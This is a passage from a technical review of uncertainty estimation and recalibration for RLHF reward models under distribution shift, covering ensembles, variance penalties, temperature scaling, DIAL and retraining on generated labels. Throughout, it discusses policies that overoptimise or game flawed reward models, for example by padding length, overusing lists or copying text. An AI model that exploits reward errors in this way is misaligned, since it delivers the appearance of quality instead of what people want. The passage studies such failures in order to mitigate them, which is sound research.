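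All four methods had an ECE below 10 percentage points at the two sizes *RewardUQ* examined closely, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. These ECEs measure the calibration of probabilities calculated from the average scores, so they do not test the intervals. To test the intervals, *RewardUQ* introduces a bound calibration error, which rises when the observed frequency of a preference is above the predicted upper bound or below the lower one. This error was below 1 percentage point for the same models. However, bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error, so a low value shows that the intervals are wide enough, but not that they are useful. The bound error of the MLP ensemble rose sharply at the largest size, with the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model.

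### Why these calibration errors are low

An ECE below 10 points need not contradict the 14.5 points that LeVine and colleagues found on English summaries or the 20.0 points they found on translated ones. They tested one small DeBERTa model as its developers had released it, whereas *RewardUQ* chose its training settings on about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback and rejected any with an ECE above 5 points there. An ECE that starts below 5 points and stays below 10 after a change of dataset could still have nearly doubled.

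RewardBench tests a different shift from translation because its pairs are in fluent English. The 0.6-billion-parameter models in *RewardUQ* assigned many probabilities close to 50%, which keeps the expected calibration error (ECE) low when accuracy is modest.

Reward models can be well calibrated even on the summary data that LeVine and colleagues used. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on the Reddit comparisons and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. The probabilities were well calibrated overall, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. Accuracy barely changed between the two sources, going from 61.8% on Reddit posts to 61.4% on news with 417 million parameters, and from 64.8% to 65.9% with 1.3 billion. The shift to news was therefore mild for these models, so the results don't show that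 they would stay calibrated under a shift that lowered their accuracy.

### Members that are wrong together

Gleave and Irving also found that disagreement among an ensemble's members only weakly identified the pairs that the ensemble misjudged. They built the ensemble by copying one pretrained language model several times, giving each copy a new final layer, and training each copy on a random half of the comparisons.

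To measure the error exactly, they used a reward model trained on all the human comparisons as an oracle and drew artificial labels from its probabilities. They could then train an ensemble on some of these labels and compare its predictions with the true probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. If disagreement and error are jointly normal after rescaling, a correlation of 0.36 means that of two random pairs, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

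In a second test, Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to select which comparisons to label, taking one pair out of 16 at each step for a total of 4,096 labels. Selecting the pairs on which its members disagreed most did not improve accuracy significantly over random selection. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. A developer could train thousands of members or pretrain several language models, but pretraining is expensive.

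Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They trained five reward models from each, and repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks. On familiar validation pairs, the reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

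The reward models had similar accuracies but differed greatly on other responses. In best-of-16 sampling, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners more than half the time. Reward models scored the winner higher if they shared a pretraining run with the model that chose it, so they shared some of that model's errors. As a policy trained against one reward model, different reward models increasingly disagreed on how to rank its responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement therefore rises with distribution shift, but ensemble members that share pretraining disagree less.

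An ensemble of reward models from five pretraining runs was also more useful than one from a single run. In best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, with the largest models and the average of the members' scores, responses beat those of the initial policy at these rates:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

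The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. With PaLM 2 as the judge, ensembles still did better than single models, but the loss of quality during reinforcement learning was more visible.

Even in the more varied ensembles, all members shared some errors. Helpful-assistant policies trained against these ensembles gave roughly 50% of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, policies trained against the individual members drifted in the same direction, so the members' scores did little to reveal the problem.

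Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles estimate uncertainty. Members tend to disagree about inputs near the boundary between good and bad, but they can extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. If every member has learned that slightly longer summaries are better, they may all give a very long one a high score. The researchers expect the same weakness in Monte Carlo dropout, because it does not measure distance from the training data either. The Bayesian head becomes more uncertain in directions that its training pairs did not cover, but only if the language model represents the unfamiliar response differently from familiar ones.

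### Penalising uncertain responses

An ensemble may still help if its members make enough separate mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a constant λ times the variance. The third lowers the score of any response that the members disagree about. The invented example below uses λ = 0.5.

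| Response | Members' scores | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Overrated by one member | 4.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Overrated by all members | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 4.00 |

The second response ranks above the ordinary one under the average but below it under the two conservative rules. The third response ranks first under all three rules because the members' scores for it agree.

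Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five reward models, each with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, they saw no overoptimisation with either conservative rule, but averaging led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it.

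Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with little loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

Coste and colleagues also recorded how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. When the policy trained on the average score, the variance of their scores grew to almost three times its initial value without label noise and about 2.5 times with it. With the variance penalty and label noise, the variance rose by only about 20%. The penalty therefore kept the policy closer to responses on which the members agreed.

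The two studies are compatible because their tests detect different errors. Coste and colleagues used a gold model to define quality, so if that model and the ensemble both overrate long answers, a policy that writes long answers appears to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences, used a second judge and examined what the policies wrote, so they could find errors shared by every ensemble member. Both studies support using an ensemble, but only the results of Coste and colleagues suggest that it might solve the problem.

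The contribution of the uncertainty estimate itself is less clear. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average usually matched or nearly matched the rules that penalise disagreement. The conservative rules were slightly better only with smaller models on Reddit summaries. Much of an ensemble's benefit may therefore come from averaging out the members' separate errors, which requires no uncertainty estimate. Coste and colleagues, however, found a larger advantage for the conservative rules, particularly with noisy labels and small reward models.

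Penalties of this kind assume that the error in the reward is never larger than some function of the estimated uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. That paper uses ensembles that estimate the value of actions in reinforcement learning, not language reward models, but the penalties on language models need the same assumption. The response in the table that all five members overrate violates it, because its variance is almost zero and its error is large. A penalty can also discourage good behaviour if the policy finds a better kind of answer that the training data didn't contain, since the members may disagree about that answer and the penalty will then lower its score.

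### The cost of independent members

Ensembles need more computing resources as their members become more independent. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that ten separate reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma take up about 90 gigabytes. The study instead trained one model part of the way and then attached nine more scoring layers, so that a single pass through the network produces ten scores. Although all ten members learned from the same data, their scores differed by more than constant offsets, so the disagreement depended partly on the response being scored. The experiment does not show whether disagreement was larger for responses that the members misjudged.

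*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimating uncertainty from one trained reward model, because even ensembles built from small weight updates need extra memory and computation. But methods that use less memory and computation generally share more of the network. In the MLP ensemble from *RewardUQ*, all 20 members take the same representation of a response as input. If the language model represents a padded answer much like a good one, none of the members can distinguish the two.

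### Intervals fitted to familiar data

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts quantiles, which are the values that given shares of the possible scores fall below. It compares this model with dropout, ensembles and conformal methods. A conformal method uses a model's errors on held-out labelled data to set the width of its intervals, so that they contain a chosen share of the true values, such as 90%. The intervals will contain the same share of true values in new data only if those data resemble the held-out data.

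The researchers held out 20% of each training set to fit the intervals and evaluated the methods on the same dataset's test set, so the comparison doesn't show how reliable the intervals are under distribution shift. One of the conformal methods corrects for covariate shift by reweighting the held-out data, but its weights are the kind of probability ratios that become unstable when a policy moves far from its starting point.

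The evaluation itself would work well for testing uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. It ranks the test responses by estimated uncertainty, keeps the half with the lowest uncertainty and measures the errors in their scores. If the uncertainty estimate is informative, those errors should be smaller than the errors on the whole test set. Running the same test on responses from successive policies would show whether the estimate stays informative as the policy changes.

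One recent study does compare errors on familiar and unfamiliar data. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) examines a process reward model, which scores partly written solutions. The correct score q is the probability that the policy will go on to reach the right answer, so it depends on which policy finishes the solution. The study splits the error after a change of policy into two parts:

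score − q(new policy) = [score − q(old policy)] + [q(old policy) − q(new policy)]

Suppose the old policy succeeds from a certain step 70% of the time and the new one 40% of the time. A reward model that learned the old policy's success rate perfectly would score the step 30 percentage points too high. The models in an ensemble trained this way would all predict 70%, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal the error. Ordinary reward models judge complete responses, so they don't have this source of error.

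In the study, scores were too high on average on familiar problems, and the overestimate was larger on MathVision, a set of unfamiliar problems. The researchers interpret this bias as evidence of the second part, the error from the change of policy, so it may not appear in ordinary reward models. Averaging several process reward models would reduce their random errors but not an upward bias they all share.

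## Recalibrating and retraining for the new distribution

If a reward model is overconfident on new text, developers can correct its confidence by rescaling its margins, which leaves every ranking unchanged. Correcting the rankings requires retraining the model, with or without new labels. Researchers have tested recalibration under shift mainly on classifiers, and in trials of retraining they have mostly measured accuracy or the quality of the policy.

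### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every margin by one positive constant T, the temperature, so a pair with margin m gets the probability

P = σ(m / T)

The developer takes labelled pairs that the reward model did not train on, computes their margins, and finds the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss. The developer then uses this T for all later pairs and leaves the network unchanged. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this method was often the most effective of several corrections for image and text classifiers.

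At the best T, the labelled pairs satisfy

average of |m| × (confidence − outcome) = 0

with outcomes of 1 and 0, as in the Brier score. The constant balances overconfidence on some pairs against underconfidence on others, and pairs with wide margins count most. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the loss has a single minimum if the model misjudges at least one pair. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence rises to 100%. With five labelled pairs and a true accuracy of 65%, this would happen 12% of the time. One safeguard they describe is to allow only temperatures of 1 or more, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

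In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the reward model was 90% confident but only 75% accurate on familiar data. Halving the margins lowered its confidence to 75%, so the temperature fitted to those high-confidence pairs is 2. After the mild shift, accuracy falls to 65%, but dividing by 2 still gives 75% confidence, leaving a gap of 10 points. The last row adds a further shift.

| Pairs | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence at T = 2 | T that would match accuracy |
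|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 75% | 90% | 75% | 2.0 |
| Mild shift | 65% | 90% | 75% | 3.5 |
| Further shift | 55% | 90% | 75% | 10.9 |

Dividing every reward by the same positive T does not change which response scores higher, so accuracy stays at 65%. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking, and in reinforcement learning a larger KL penalty can replace rescaling. Recalibration therefore matters most to developers who use the probabilities directly, for example to decide which pairs to send to a person.

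Temperature scaling also can't calibrate a reward model that is usually wrong, as GRM-Llama3-8B was on encoded prompts, because even an infinite temperature only lowers its confidence to 50%.

This correction can be exact when the new labellers are less consistent than the old ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates such labellers by dividing the true score differences by a temperature. If the new labellers differ only in this way, a single constant corrects the confidence at every margin. A change in the text itself may not lower accuracy in the same regular pattern.

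### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits two constants instead of one:

P = σ(a × m + b)

The developer again chooses them by log loss on held-out labels. Setting b to zero and a to 1/T gives temperature scaling.

For preference pairs, b should be zero. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of m and should turn P into 1 − P, which requires b = 0. If the researcher enters every pair with the preferred response first, b grows without limit during fitting. Entering each pair in both orders prevents this and also corrects the ECE.

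A nonzero b can also change the predicted winner. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a margin of −0.3 gives the first response a 55% probability of winning, although it has the lower score. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a classifier's predicted class. The constant b is more useful for judging single answers, where it can adjust for the share of answers that are correct.

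### How many new labels recalibration needs

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019) tested classifiers on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that traditional corrections fitted after training fell short. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) explains that this happens because the best correction for the calibration data differs from the best one for the shifted data.

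There is less evidence on reward models. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits temperatures on 11,026 preference pairs and reports log loss and Brier score on 11,535 others with different prompts. This measures the quality of the probabilities on held-out data, but it does not test how well a fitted temperature works after a distribution shift.

A developer can refit T on labels from the new distribution. Suppose the new pairs all have a margin of 2.20 and the true accuracy is 65%. With 100 labels, the measured accuracy will fall between about 56% and 74% in 95% of samples, giving temperatures from about 2 to 10. With 1,000 labels, the range narrows to 62–68%, or temperatures from 2.9 to 4.5. A hundred labels are therefore enough to reveal severe overconfidence but too few to correct it precisely. Agnihotri and Kapoor still got a useful gain from 100 new labels. Refitting Platt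 scaling on them lowered their judge's ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090, but they measured single answers, not preference pairs.

Some methods don't need new labels. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) estimates the size of a shift by comparing a classifier's outputs on the new data with its outputs on deliberately corrupted familiar data. This approach could be misleading for reward models. In the translation tests by LeVine and colleagues, translating the summaries lowered accuracy more than translating the posts did, but lowered confidence less. Someone looking only at average confidence would conclude that translating the posts was the larger shift.

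If the policy keeps training after the refit, the correction becomes outdated. A developer who refits at the mild shift in the table will use a temperature of 3.5, which gives 65% confidence. Once accuracy drops to 55%, the gap is 10 points again. The developer then needs new labels, because unchanged margins do not reveal the drop in accuracy.

A single temperature also can't correct errors that vary between inputs. Mattei and Loureiro describe extensions in which a neural network sets a temperature for each input. If the network set a temperature for each pair of responses, the same response would still win, because every temperature is positive, but the margins could shrink more on unfamiliar responses than on familiar ones. The network would need labelled examples of both kinds to learn the difference.

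### Unlabelled text from the new domain

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, a method for improving accuracy in a new domain without labels from that domain. DIAL uses labelled preference pairs from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain, such as Korean. It trains the network to represent both domains in the same way, so that what the network learns from the English labels can also apply to Korean.

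The reward model is a language model with two output layers. The reward layer gives the score and is trained on the source pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other layer, the critic, assigns a number to each prompt-response pair and is trained to maximize the difference between the two domains' average numbers. A penalty limits how steeply this number can change, so the largest achievable difference approximates the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The language model is then updated to reduce the Wasserstein distance between its representations of the two domains. Training alternates between these steps until, ideally, the critic can no longer separate the domains.

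Wu and Choudhury trained Gemma-2B this way under four kinds of shift. The table compares the results with those of a reward model trained only on source labels and one trained on labelled target data. The last row gives the rank correlation with human scores, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
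| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to the full safety dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL matched the model trained with target labels across languages, but on essays it closed only about a seventh of the gap. The researchers suggest that the fragments, which have 10 to 100 words, and the essays, which have 200 to 600, differ too much to align easily. Training the network to predict the next words of the same unlabelled target text gave no average gain across languages, but did about as well as DIAL on essays. The safety test involves little shift, because the ten examples come from the same dataset as the target.

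The language result is also less useful than it looks, because the researchers made the Korean, Thai and Chinese data by machine-translating labelled English pairs and keeping the labels. A developer with the same translation software could do this too and train on the translated pairs directly, without collecting new labels. Training on both the English and translated pairs gave 68%, slightly more than DIAL. The case for DIAL is stronger when no such conversion exists, as with essays, but DIAL helped least on essays.

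Wu and Choudhury then applied the method during PPO. The prompts were 227 questions that a chat model should either answer or refuse, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass of PPO, the policy generated one response per prompt, and they adapted the reward model to these unlabelled responses before the next pass. A larger language model classified each response as complying or refusing, which determined the true reward.

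Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The results of this test do not include the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. None of the DIAL experiments measures calibration. If the network represents unfamiliar responses more like familiar ones, their margins may grow, and confidence could rise more than accuracy.

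### When matching the two domains goes wrong

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the error in the target domain. They define the error as the average probability that the reward model assigns to the worse response, and derive

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and K limits how fast the score can change from one response to another. The argument assumes that one true reward ranks the responses in both domains. If people in the new domain prefer something else, the error can be large even when W is small.

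Even with one true reward, matching the representations can pair good responses with bad ones. Suppose half of the labelled responses are good, but after some training 90% of the policy's responses are good. The two sets of representations can match exactly only if 40% of the policy's responses are good but have representations like those of bad labelled responses. A policy that improves will change the share of good responses in this way, so DIAL is safer to use when a change of language or style leaves that share the same.

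The researchers identify a related failure in a task where the reward model must pick the food that does not belong in a list. If each source list is fruit with one vegetable and each target list is vegetables with one fruit, the network can align fruit with vegetables and still learn the rule "not fruit", which gives wrong answers on the target lists. This failure did not dominate in their tests, where DIAL did better than source-only training in all 20 transfers between food categories and raised average accuracy from 32% to 56% (guessing gives 20%).

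### Retraining on the policy's own samples

An earlier method, Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), specifically addresses the shift that RLHF creates. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first run ordinary RLHF, then retrain the reward model using samples from the resulting policy, and finally train a new policy from the original starting point. RLP needs no human labels beyond the first set.

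In the more successful version, the policy writes ten responses to each request, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least five responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. If no group is that large, the method discards the request. The method adds the generated pairs to the original preference data. This assumes that the answer a policy gives most often is usually better than its other answers.

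The other version generates no labels and instead trains the reward model to represent two responses to the same request similarly. It assumes that the responses share the information that matters and differ only superficially. This is an odd assumption for a reward model, which has to tell such responses apart, although training on the human preference pairs still teaches it to do so.

Lang and colleagues tested both versions on LLaMA-7B and measured how often the policy's responses beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On the 805 AlpacaFarm requests, simulated judges preferred the PPO policy's responses 46.8% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the version without generated labels and 50.2% for the version with them. With human labels and human judges, the rates were 55.1%, 56.5% and 57.4%, in the same order. A win rate on 805 requests has a margin of error of about 3.5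 points, so the gain among human judges may be partly due to chance.

These results measure policy quality, and the study does not report the retrained reward models' accuracy or calibration. In later experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, however, a baseline that used the same general approach, with synthetic labels, did worse on summaries than ordinary PPO.

### Errors in generated labels

Generated labels can repeat the reward model's own mistakes. Lang and colleagues compared several ways to produce such labels and checked each against AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator.

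| How the labels were produced | Accuracy of labels | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No generated labels (PPO) | – | 46.8% |
| The policy compares two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| The old reward model compares two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, all requests | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, only if it has half the responses | 59% | 50.2% |

Even the best labels were wrong 41% of the time. The old reward model was right on only 56% of pairs in which both responses came from the policy trained against it, though such responses may be so close in quality that any judge would struggle to rank them.

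Training on the old reward model's labels raised the win rate by 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 points for the best method. Those labels add no outside information about what people prefer, so some of the benefit may come from training the reward model and policy a second time. Single runs could also differ by this much, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new labels contributed.

More data helps with random errors but not with systematic ones. Suppose length has no effect on what people prefer, so the longer response wins half of the human-labelled pairs, but it wins 60% of the generated ones. If a reward model is trained on equal numbers of both, the longer response wins 55% of its training pairs, and the model learns a margin of 0.20 in favour of length. Adding more generated pairs moves this margin towards 0.41. In the actual experiment, preferred responses averaged 510 characters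 and rejected ones 449. The longer answers may have been better, but a preference for length is also a common error of reward models, and the retrained policy wrote longer answers in the researchers' example.

Grouping responses by meaning avoids relying entirely on the reward model, but errors can still carry over into the new preference pairs. If PPO has trained the policy to make the same false claim in eight of ten responses, those eight form the largest group, and the generated pair favors the claim. The method also discards many open-ended requests, such as one for a five-word sentence about the writer's day, because responses to them rarely agree in meaning. The reward model therefore gets no new data on these requests, where consistency is a poor guide to quality.

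Generated labels can damage calibration even when they leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose a reward model is 65% confident in a set of pairs and ranks 65% of them correctly. If it is then trained on labels taken from its own rankings, every label matches its ranking, so the loss falls as its confidence approaches 100%, while its accuracy stays at 65%. Testing it against those labels would not reveal the overconfidence, because they would show it as always correct. Using its probabilities as targets instead would avoid the overconfidence, but the model would learn nothing because its current predictions would already minimise the loss.

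### Fresh labels from people

Importance weighting works only if the old pairs cover what the new policy writes, DIAL only if representations match in the right way, and RLP only if frequent answers are good. New human comparisons of the current policy's responses avoid these assumptions and require only that labellers judge by the rule the developer wants. People can also contradict the reward model on the responses it overrates, whereas the members of an ensemble may share an error.

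Human labels go out of date as the policy changes, so Meta kept collecting new ones for Llama 2-Chat. Lang and colleagues argue against repeated collection because it complicates training and requires developers to maintain label quality over a long period. They did not compare their method, RLP, with a reward model trained on fresh human labels, so their results don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by not collecting them.

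The closest evidence comes from the models that Wu and Choudhury trained on labelled target data. On essays, their correlation was 0.86, against 0.56 for DIAL, which suggests that labels from the new distribution are hard to replace when the shift is large. Across languages, adding the source pairs to the labelled target pairs raised accuracy from 66% to 68%, which is a reason to keep the old comparisons when retraining. However, these datasets were fixed, so the results may not carry over to a policy that changes during training.

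New labels can repair both accuracy and calibration if the developer keeps some out of training. A reward model may fit its training pairs too closely, so a temperature fitted on those pairs would be too low. A developer with 5,000 new comparisons might use 4,000 for retraining, 500 to fit the temperature, and 500 to test the result. The accuracy estimate from 500 pairs would still have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

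New labels are also the only direct evidence when people's preferences have changed. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to avoid retraining by giving a model a few labelled pairs from a new person alongside the pair it has to judge. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer's predicted probabilities can remain wrong even with unlimited examples. The transformer averages the labels and multiplies the result by a fixed constant, but the average does not grow in proportion to the strength of the preference.

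With one feature, a constant that correctly recovers a margin of 1 turns a true margin of 3 into 1.96. The model then predicts 88% instead of 95%, so it ranks the responses correctly but is underconfident. The researchers show that adding the time people take to decide can remove the error in theory, because quick choices indicate strong preferences. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to enough of the same labels would also recover the margin of 3, so the limitation comes from the simple transformer, not the labels.
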